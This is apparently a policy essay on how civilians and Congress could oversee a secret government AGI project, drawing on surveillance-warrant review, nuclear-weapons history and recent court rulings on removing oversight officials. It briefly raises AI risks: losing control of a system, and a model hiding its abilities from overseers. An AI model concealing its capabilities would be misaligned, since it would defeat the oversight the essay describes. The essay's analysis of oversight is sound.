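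The hardest case is deciding how much risk to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set the limits. But whether to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe depends partly on what would happen if the project stopped, which is a question of strategy. It seems better for Congress to set the limit by law, and for the board to decide only whether the project has shown that a model is within it. The estimates are so uncertain that a board member could still adjust one to reach a preferred result, but elected politicians would at least be responsible for the value judgement.

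A board that reviews only technical safety might also pass a model that carried out every order perfectly, including an order to help a president stay in office illegally. A board with the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes would mainly guard against losing control of a system. She says the danger of concentrated power is outside the scope of her paper but deserves serious thought.

### Civilians who already approve secret operations

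Britain and the Netherlands both give civilians a veto over some of their governments' most secret work. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister who authorises intercepting someone's communications must normally get approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews whether the minister had good grounds to consider the interception necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal only to the chief commissioner. In an urgent case the interception can begin at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can end it.

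The Dutch equivalent is the TIB, a three-member committee that began work in 2018. At least two of its members must be experienced judges, and the third has usually been a technical expert. The committee reviews ministers' permission for hacking and interception before the intelligence services act. Its refusal is binding, although a service can submit a better-argued request.

Refusals are uncommon in both countries. The British commissioners refuse well under 1% of warrants, according to their annual reports, and the Dutch committee found about one in 20 of some 2,000 requests unlawful in its first year. These low rates might mean that the reviewers are too lenient, or that officials prepare their requests carefully because they know a judge will read them. Outsiders at least have many requests to study. An AGI board that voted four times a year and refused at the Dutch rate would refuse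 about once every five years, so it would take outsiders a very long time to tell whether the board was careful or captured.

Surveillance warrants are also easier to judge. A request usually names a target, a method and a period of a few months, and the judges apply a legal test that courts have used for decades. If they make a mistake, it mostly harms a limited number of people, and they can correct it when the warrant comes up for renewal. An AGI board would have no settled test and few earlier decisions to learn from. It would have to predict how a new kind of system will behave, rather than rule on what officials plan to do, and a serious mistake might be permanent.

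The Dutch experience also suggests that a government may narrow a veto when it obstructs the people subject to it. The intelligence services complained that prior review was too slow and rigid for operations against foreign hackers. The government responded with a bill that moved some of the review of technical risks from the committee to another watchdog, which checks operations while they are under way. The committee's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned over the plan in 2022, and the law took effect in 2024. The change was not simply a loss of oversight, because the other watchdog gained the power to stop an operation. But for an AGI, a check that comes after the work has begun may be too late.

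### Enforcing a refusal against a president

An act of Congress could make it illegal to train a model without the board's approval. The board would still have no soldiers or police to enforce this, and the president might claim that his constitutional role as commander-in-chief lets him continue training it. He could also dismiss the members who voted no, if the courts allowed it.

The courts have stopped a president in a comparable case. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this, and he returned the mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. That reasoning would favour the board. But Truman acted in public, and the steel companies could sue. There might be no one in a position to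 sue over a secret AGI project, and the Justice Department, which normally represents federal agencies in court, answers to the president. The statute should therefore let the board hire its own lawyers and sue, although judges might still decline to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch.

Congress could also use its control of funding to forbid the project to spend anything on a model that the board had not approved. Federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available can face criminal penalties, although they are almost never prosecuted.

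The British system relies on a similar threat. Intercepting communications without lawful authority is a crime, so an engineer has a personal reason to ask whether a judge has approved the warrant. Congress could likewise make it a crime to start a training run without the board's approval. An American president can pardon federal crimes, so the law would not stop a president who had decided to break it and had loyal staff. But he would need engineers, security officers and contractors willing to rely on a pardon, and any of them could refuse or tell Congress. This protection is strongest early in the project, before the AI system can do those people's jobs.

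## What civilian scientists and officials achieved over nuclear weapons

The American atomic bomb is the best-documented case of civilians trying to steer a secret military technology. Many of them held clearances, understood the weapon and knew the officials in charge, advantages that an AGI overseer would struggle to get. They mostly failed to change how the government built and used nuclear weapons, but they helped decide who would own them.

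| Who | What they could see | Formal power | What they asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee, 1945 | Nearly everything about the project | Advice to the president | An attack as soon as possible, without warning | The military carried it out |
| Its Scientific Panel, 1945 | The bomb, but little about Japan | Advice to the committee | Military use, after telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb | Military use, after only a vague hint to Stalin |
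| Franck's committee, 1945 | Their own laboratory's work | None | A demonstration before any attack | The panel and the Interim Committee rejected it |
| Szilard's petitioners, 1945 | Their own laboratory's work | None | No attack unless Japan had refused published terms | The petition never reached Truman |
| The scientists' campaign, 1945–46 | Their wartime work, much of it still secret | None | Civilian control of atomic energy | Congress created a civilian commission |
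| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Nearly everything about the weapon | Advice to that commission | No crash programme for a hydrogen bomb | Truman ordered work to go ahead |

### The Interim Committee

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, formed the Interim Committee in early May 1945 to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. The Nuclear Museum lists eight members, all civilians. They included James Byrnes, who represented President Truman and soon became Secretary of State, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime research. Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, physicists with leading roles in the Manhattan Project, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel.

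On 31 May the committee considered Lawrence's suggestion to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese first, as an alternative to bombing a city. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the weapon's shock value. They recommended attacking a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

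By then most officials already assumed that the military would use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told Truman in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans", and the National Security Archive (2017), which publishes declassified documents, takes a similar view. If Norris is right, the committee was mostly deciding how to use the bomb, and a member who questioned whether to use it would have had to overturn years of planning.

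One civilian, Stimson, did change the plan by removing Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the target list because of its cultural importance. The officers and scientists who chose targets had put it near the top. Groves repeatedly tried to put it back, but Truman backed Stimson at the Potsdam conference in July, and Nagasaki took Kyoto's place. Stimson could overrule Groves because he was his superior and learned of the targets in time. An outside overseer might also learn of a plan in time, but would not have Stimson's authority to change it.

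The discussion of Kyoto seems to have left Truman with a false idea of the other targets. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the bomb was not meant for women and children, but every target on the list was a city. Truman could have asked for any document, but nobody around him had the job of checking that he understood the plan.

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, was the only committee member to dissent in writing. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a "preliminary warning". Some evidence suggests that he also made this proposal to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

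### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In 1944, many of the project's scientists were becoming less afraid of a German bomb and more afraid of a postwar arms race (Byers 2002). Some of the most worried worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where on 2 June 1945 Compton briefed the staff on the Interim Committee's conclusions. Seven staff members, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a response on 11 June.

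*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that if nations could agree to prevent nuclear war, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust they needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to other countries' representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, it said, the United States should start the arms race as late as it could, because it was five or six years from having a large stockpile and rivals would join the race more reluctantly if they had to guess whether the bomb worked.

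The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a demonstration would also have shown every rival that the bomb worked. But the scientists were about right that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson with a note questioning it, and then sat on the panel that considered the same question. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and claimed no "special competence" in political and military problems. The Interim Committee agreed five days later. A military censor eventually inked out parts of the Franck Report and softened others. The censor changed the scientists'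 statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" into an objection to "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried to reach Truman. His first version of a petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. He rewrote it to broaden its support, and 70 people, including Szilard, signed the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). This version opposed an attack unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

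Szilard's petition went to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. According to the Nuclear Museum, an assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves was already looking for ways to act against Szilard. In a letter of 4 July (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*), he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, about a meeting. Officials later drew up lists that graded the petition's signers "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the lists were used to punish the signers.

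Even if the petition had been delivered promptly, there would have been little time to act on it. Malloy's *Four Days in May* reports that on 25 July, eight days after the date on the petition, an order approved by Stimson directed the Air Force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The Allies published surrender terms the next day without mentioning the bomb, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could therefore have claimed to have met most of the petition's conditions without reading it.

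The Scientific Panel had no vote, but this probably made no difference because its four members supported the attack. They had also helped to build the bomb, and they knew too little about Japan's military position to judge whether the war might end without it. The Chicago dissenters had no vote either, and they could lawfully reach the president only through the people they were criticising.

The dissenters did not speak for all their colleagues. In July the chemist Farrington Daniels polled 150 scientists at the laboratory. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, but 46% chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, an option vague enough that either side could claim its supporters. If the scientists had been able to advise Truman directly, he might have considered alternatives, but their advice would have been divided.

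### The fight over who would own the atom

After Hiroshima, scientists could acknowledge the bomb publicly and argue about what should happen next. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had already drafted the department's bill to govern atomic energy and had attended the Interim Committee's meeting on 19 July 1945. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to sit on the commission or be the administrator, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee at first held only one day of hearings.

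The best-connected scientists gave the bill's opponents little help. Bush and Conant defended the bill, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it. Oppenheimer had doubts about the timing but raised them privately with Byrnes. According to State Department minutes of 23 October, Byrnes recalled telling Oppenheimer that he admired his scientific work but did not believe Oppenheimer knew the facts or carried the responsibility. The Interim Committee could not help either, because the government could dissolve it at any time. Other State Department minutes from that month record that the secretaries of state, war and the navy were wondering whether to keep it.

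Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York instead lobbied Congress, spoke to churches and unions, and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Brien McMahon chaired a special committee on atomic energy and in December introduced a rival bill to create a full-time civilian commission.

In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and support for military control revived. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with a broad right to review the work of the planned Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists and their allies encouraged people to write in protest, and Vandenberg limited the board to military matters. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It transferred the bombs, the nuclear materials and the plants that made them to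 the new commission, and Truman appointed five civilians to run it.

Vandenberg's board became the Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could monitor the civilian commission. The committee could decide for itself which of the commission's activities concerned military uses, and the commission then had to consult it about them. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could appeal through the service secretaries to the president. Civilians overseeing a military AGI project would want the same two rights.

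The scientists' campaign deserves only part of the credit for civilian control. Without it, Congress might well have passed the May-Johnson bill in October, before anyone could organise against it. But Truman's budget director also objected that the bill would put the commission too far beyond the president's control, and by the end of November Truman favoured a civilian commission. The scientists also lost an important argument over secrecy, since the final law kept strict controls on nuclear information.

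### Civilian ownership and the growth of the arsenal

The new commission did not restrain weapons production. According to declassified government figures, the United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947, 299 in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960. The low early figures mostly reflected ageing reactors and the departure of wartime staff, and the commissioners worked hard to raise them. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* records that in 1950 all its production facilities ran at full capacity while officials planned new ones. The civilian commission owned the factories, but the president set their production targets after hearing from the armed forces.

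Civilian ownership had more effect on who held the finished weapons. In July 1948 the military asked for custody of the bombs and Truman refused, partly because he did not want an officer deciding when to use one. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the complete weapons until April 1951, when Truman sent the Air Force nine nuclear cores during the Korean War. Transfers continued through the 1950s, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the arsenal. Civilian custody was a physical check on unauthorised use for a few years, but it depended on presidents continuing to support it.

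### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led some scientists and officials to demand a crash programme for the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. The 1946 act had created this committee of nine outsiders to advise on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant and Fermi were members. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, physical scientists dominated it so thoroughly that the commission soon saw the need for a separate advisory committee on the life sciences.

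Few advisers have had better access than the General Advisory Committee. Eight of its members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from a senior State Department official, the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It also warned that the bomb's power had no upper limit, because adding more of a cheap fuel would make a larger explosion. The area that a blast damages grows roughly with its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would damage about 100 times the area.

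All eight opposed a crash programme to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never produce the weapon, which "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They expected physical evidence to reveal any test that broke the pledge. None of the eight asked for disarmament, and their report called for more work on tactical nuclear weapons.

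In November the commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme. David Lilienthal, the chairman, voted with the majority, and Lewis Strauss was one of the two in favour. Truman was free to ignore the vote. The Joint Chiefs wanted the bomb, and so did McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the commission for Congress. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. They reported on 31 January 1950 in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes by Lilienthal's account. Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, was told that it could, and ordered the work to go ahead.

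Senator Johnson had revealed on television in November that the United States was working on a superbomb, but officials kept the committee's report arguing against it secret until 1974. The advisers had asked the commission to declassify enough to explain publicly why the United States would hold back. This may have been their most important request, because the scientists of 1946 had succeeded by arguing in public.

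It is still unclear whether the committee was right. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, so it could probably have waited and still deterred an attack. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint. The technical doubts lasted only until early 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Oppenheimer then stopped resisting, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. An AGI board that objected to a system mainly because it might not work would likewise lose its main objection once the system worked.

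### The Oppenheimer case

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but kept a clearance as a consultant to the commission. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The commission's charges included his past friendships with communists, his lies to security officers about an approach made on the Soviet Union's behalf, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

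A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he had to leave the room during some of the evidence. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June the commissioners, now led by Strauss, agreed by four votes to one, a day before his contract was due to expire. They said they were judging his character and associations rather than his advice. In 2022 the Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

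Officials had more against Oppenheimer than his opinions, because he had admitted lying to security officers. But the commission had known most of his personal history when it cleared him in 1947, and he had since opposed a weapon that Strauss and the Air Force badly wanted. Other advisers could see that they risked similar punishment if they did the same, though nobody can measure how many kept quiet as a result. Members of an AGI oversight body would face this risk whenever the agency they criticised controlled their clearances.

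### What carries over to AGI

By the time the Interim Committee met, officials had spent years assuming that they would use the bomb, and nobody had a duty to reopen the question. An AGI overseer should therefore ask what the project's leaders intend to do with the system while they are still planning to train it. A safety review just before deployment would come after they had spent the money and made promises about the results.

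The scientists had no formal power in 1945 or 1946, but they had more influence in 1946, when the public knew about the bomb and legislators could respond to voters. For an AGI project, a legal duty to disclose its existence and basic purpose might therefore do more good than another seat on a secret advisory committee. But publicity can also help opponents of civilian control, as news of the Canadian spy case did, and disclosure would be harder to justify if the project's existence were the secret a rival most wanted.

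In 1945 nearly every American who understood the bomb worked for the government or its contractors and could not discuss it. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this state involvement with AI, which private companies have developed with little government control. Many AI researchers can already describe the dangers in public, and an overseer could recruit people who had never worked for the project. This advantage would shrink if a centralised project hired most AI researchers. Company executives, unlike the Chicago physicists, have commercial reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger.

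Civilian custody would be much weaker for an AI model than it was for a bomb. Civilians would have noticed if the Air Force had taken a bomb from their vault, but someone could copy an AI model's files and leave the originals in place. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help. A civilian agency that owned an AGI would have to control both the files and the computers that could run them. A similar pledge on AI to the one Fermi and Rabi proposed would also be harder to check, because training a model leaves no radioactive debris.

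The advisory committee argued that the hydrogen bomb had no foreseeable peaceful use. An AGI overseer also could not make that argument, because an AGI might help to cure diseases or run businesses. Officials who wanted to continue would therefore have much more to offer the public than the hydrogen bomb's supporters did.

The other major difference is pace. Congress and the president took almost a year after Hiroshima to settle who would own atomic energy. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. The hydrogen bomb debate ended a little over four months after Truman announced the Soviet test, enough time for about one doubling at that rate.

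## Removal, vacancies and the case for a home in Congress

Officials took away Oppenheimer's clearance without abolishing the committee he had once chaired. A president or department head can similarly disable a whole oversight body without changing the law that created it, by dismissing its members, leaving their seats empty, letting its staff go without replacing them, or not calling meetings. Because the law stays in place, Congress often has nothing to vote on.

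### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews American counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and liberty. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They can read classified documents, question agency staff and, through the Attorney General, subpoena people outside the government. They can recommend that an agency stop a programme but cannot order it to.

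Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board within the president's own office in 2004, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2007 one member resigned because White House staff had heavily edited the board's first report. Congress rebuilt the board as a separate agency that year and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure. The rebuilt board had no members until 2012, and it lacked a quorum again from early 2017 to late 2018. Presidents of both parties were slow to fill its seats.

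The board did its best-known work after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked secret files in 2013. In January 2014, a majority of the members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records had no adequate legal basis and should end. They also looked for a case in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and found none. Outsiders without clearances could not have tested the government's claims of success this way. Congress ended the programme in 2015. But the public had first learned of it from Snowden rather than from the board.

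### A similar board for military and intelligence AI

In a 2024 Just Security article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, civil liberties lawyers Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey proposed a similar overseer for AI. President Biden's budget office had just told agencies to manage the risks of their AI systems but exempted national security systems. Patel and Toomey wanted Congress to fill the gap by expanding PCLOB or creating a new body.

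Their board would review AI systems at every stage from planning to use, so its members could examine an AGI project before training began. They could see training data, test results and the models themselves. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the board about every existing or proposed national security AI system, so members wouldn't have to guess what to ask about. If a system's risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties outweighed the need it met, the board could recommend that the agency stop using it. The board would also have to seek declassification of its reports.

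Patel and Toomey would correct several of PCLOB's weaknesses. Only its chair works full-time, and most members have left after about three years of a six-year term. In 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. That was about seven cents for every $1,000 of the counterterrorism spending it was supposed to oversee, which was an estimated $175 billion in 2018. Patel and Toomey would make all members full-time, recruit some with expertise in machine learning, and pay technical staff more.

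They were thinking mainly of surveillance and discrimination. Civil liberties lawyers would probably be better at recognising preparations for a power grab than at noticing that a model was hiding its abilities. More seriously, the proposal doesn't protect members from dismissal. Patel and Toomey thought six-year terms "about right", which was reasonable when no president appeared to have dismissed a member of the rebuilt board.

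### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. When they did not, the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House also dismissed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The privacy group EPIC (2025) noted that the White House had given no reason for the dismissals, which left a single part-time member, Beth Williams.

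The board can't begin new projects without a quorum of three members, according to an interview with LeBlanc in Just Security. It lost its quorum even though Congress was due to decide in 2026 whether to renew Section 702, the law behind one of the largest surveillance programmes the board had reviewed. European officials had also relied on the board when they agreed to let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

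LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate them. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Less than six weeks later, on 1 July, the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three appeal judges reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power of removal, and the board's statute contains none. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for officials who decide cases, but PCLOB's members only analyse and advise. The judges were also not persuaded by the argument that the dismissals would leave the board without a quorum.

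The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related one (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). It did not hear arguments until November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). This is a good argument about what Congress meant in 2007, but the judges in 2025 wanted explicit words. The court appears not to have ruled by late November.

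The delay had much the same effect for Felten as losing. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) would have let him stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest, and that date passed while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. The dismissals left the board two members short of a quorum, and LeBlanc's return would supply only one. It is unclear whether the board has a quorum today.

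### The inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. These internal watchdogs would receive many of the whistleblower complaints that an AGI project might produce. A president may dismiss them for any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither.

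Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law. She still declined to reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The notice rule exists to give Congress time to object. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has long championed inspectors general, joined a Democratic colleague in asking for the reasons Trump had not given, but Congress did not make him reverse the dismissals. A special inspector general for an AGI project, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, would be just as vulnerable to dismissal unless Congress were willing to impose a penalty for breaking the rule.

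### *Trump v. Slaughter*

A stronger kind of removal protection lets a president dismiss an official only for stated causes. Congress used it for decades to shield the leaders of independent agencies, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. One of those agencies was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the causes listed in the statute.

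On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, Chief Justice John Roberts held that protection from removal is unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. He reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. Roberts also relied on the debate of 1789, described in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, in which James Madison and others in the first Congress took the same position.

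The best argument for the ruling is that voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. This argument is strong against a board whose unelected experts could stop a national project. But it depends on the president being the person voters would want in control, and one purpose of overseeing an AGI is to guard against a president who plans to stay in office unlawfully.

The ruling does not apply to every office. On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor, Vastly Expands Presidential Removal Authority* (2026). Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", and gave the Federal Reserve and the ordinary federal courts as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies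 long considered independent* (2026). The justices have shown little interest in adding exceptions. In October 2026 they declined to hear a dismissed National Labor Relations Board member's case, and National Law Review's *End of the Line* describes this as a sign that they see little reason to reopen the question.

A new AGI board would therefore face a trade-off between its powers and its members' protection from removal. If it could forbid a training run, it would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and the president could dismiss its members at will. If it only inspected and advised, its members would have a better claim to protection, provided that Congress wrote that protection into law. Even this is uncertain, because the Court has now overruled the decision that led courts to accept such protection for expert bodies without substantial executive power. James (2026), in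 *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, notes that the PCLOB case could affect other agencies too. The case may give the first real indication of how courts will treat a purely advisory watchdog.

A binding board would still have some value if the president could dismiss its members. Where the law requires a minimum number of yes votes before a project can proceed, dismissing the members who vote no doesn't add the missing votes. The president would need the Senate to confirm replacements, and the federal law on temporary appointments doesn't let him put acting members on most independent boards. However, a Senate controlled by his party might confirm the replacements quickly.

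Congress could also give the decision to judges, whom no president can dismiss. A special court already approves surveillance warrants in secret. Its judges could check whether the project had followed the law and submitted the required evidence, but they would be badly placed to judge the quality of that evidence. The arrangement might also be unconstitutional, because federal courts exist to settle legal disputes and a safety case is a prediction about a machine.

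### How an office shrinks without dismissals

GAO's October 2026 audit found that seven of the Defense Department's ten responsible-AI posts were empty in February, although nobody had dismissed the staff. The audit also found that the council that coordinates their work had earlier stopped meeting for months. Military Times reports that officials told the auditors other priorities had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI. This may well be true, but it also means that the council stopped meeting while the department was adopting the technology most likely to need its attention.

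Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that the council was "at risk of lapsing again".

The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staffing needs, but agreement does not guarantee action. The department had partly accepted an earlier recommendation to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. In September 2025, GAO reported that this recommendation was still open and that the department had sent no new information. The department also lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). General cuts like these can leave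 a safety office unstaffed even if nobody opposes it.

Congress could write minimum staff numbers and meeting dates for an AGI overseer into law, and forbid the project to spend money on training while the overseer did not meet these requirements. Without some such condition, the project could continue unaffected while its overseer was neglected.

### What moving to Congress would solve

A president cannot appoint a congressional committee's members, dismiss its staff or leave its seats empty. This is a large advantage after *Slaughter*, but an overseer in Congress would have to give up binding power.

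In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without passing a law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that the head of GAO could not order spending cuts, because Congress can remove him and someone answerable to Congress may not carry out the laws. Congress therefore can't give one of its committees a vote on whether training continues. But it can require the project to announce a step and then wait, which gives members time to respond. It can also decline to renew the project's money, which the president can't veto.

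| Kind of overseer | Can a president dismiss its leaders? | Can it forbid a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive board with binding power | Yes, after *Slaughter* | Yes, while enough members remain |
| Executive board that inspects and advises | Probably, if the statute is silent; unsettled if it gives protection | No |
| Congressional committee | No | No, but Congress as a whole can cut off the money |

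Congress should combine the first and the last. A congressional committee that received the same reports as an executive board would know at once if the president dismissed the board, and it would know what the board's members had been worried about.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has done something like this before. The law that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This was much stronger than a right to ask questions, because officials broke the law if they failed to report something important.

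The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, while most joint committees can only study a subject. It later gained control over the authorisation of the Atomic Energy Commission's spending, and certain agreements to share nuclear technology had to be submitted to the committee for a set period before they took effect. Its members kept their seats for years, hired their own cleared staff and came to know the subject well, and few others in Congress had the knowledge to argue with them.

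They used this knowledge in 1960, when a group of them toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Their report to President Kennedy helped persuade him to order coded locks for the weapons in 1962. Military officers had seen the same aircraft every day, but it took visitors with the right to enter, and a scientist who could propose a remedy, to treat the arrangement as a danger.

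But the committee was also one of the nuclear programme's strongest supporters. Its chairman had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and its former staff director made the accusation that ended Oppenheimer's career in government. It championed nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, and did much of its work in closed sessions. Some of its leading members represented New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, where nuclear laboratories and factories employed thousands of voters. By the 1970s critics saw it as a protector of the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

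An AGI committee could develop the same problem, since members from states with large data centres would have a strong incentive to volunteer. Limiting how long members may serve on it would help, though the committee would lose some expertise. Having a different committee fund the project would help more, because the overseers wouldn't have to spend their time defending its budget.

### The proposals of late 2026

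In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for a new joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It argues that automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, is a danger urgent enough to warrant decisive action by Congress. The danger applies directly to a government AGI project, which could advance a long way between two quarterly reports if it automated its own research.

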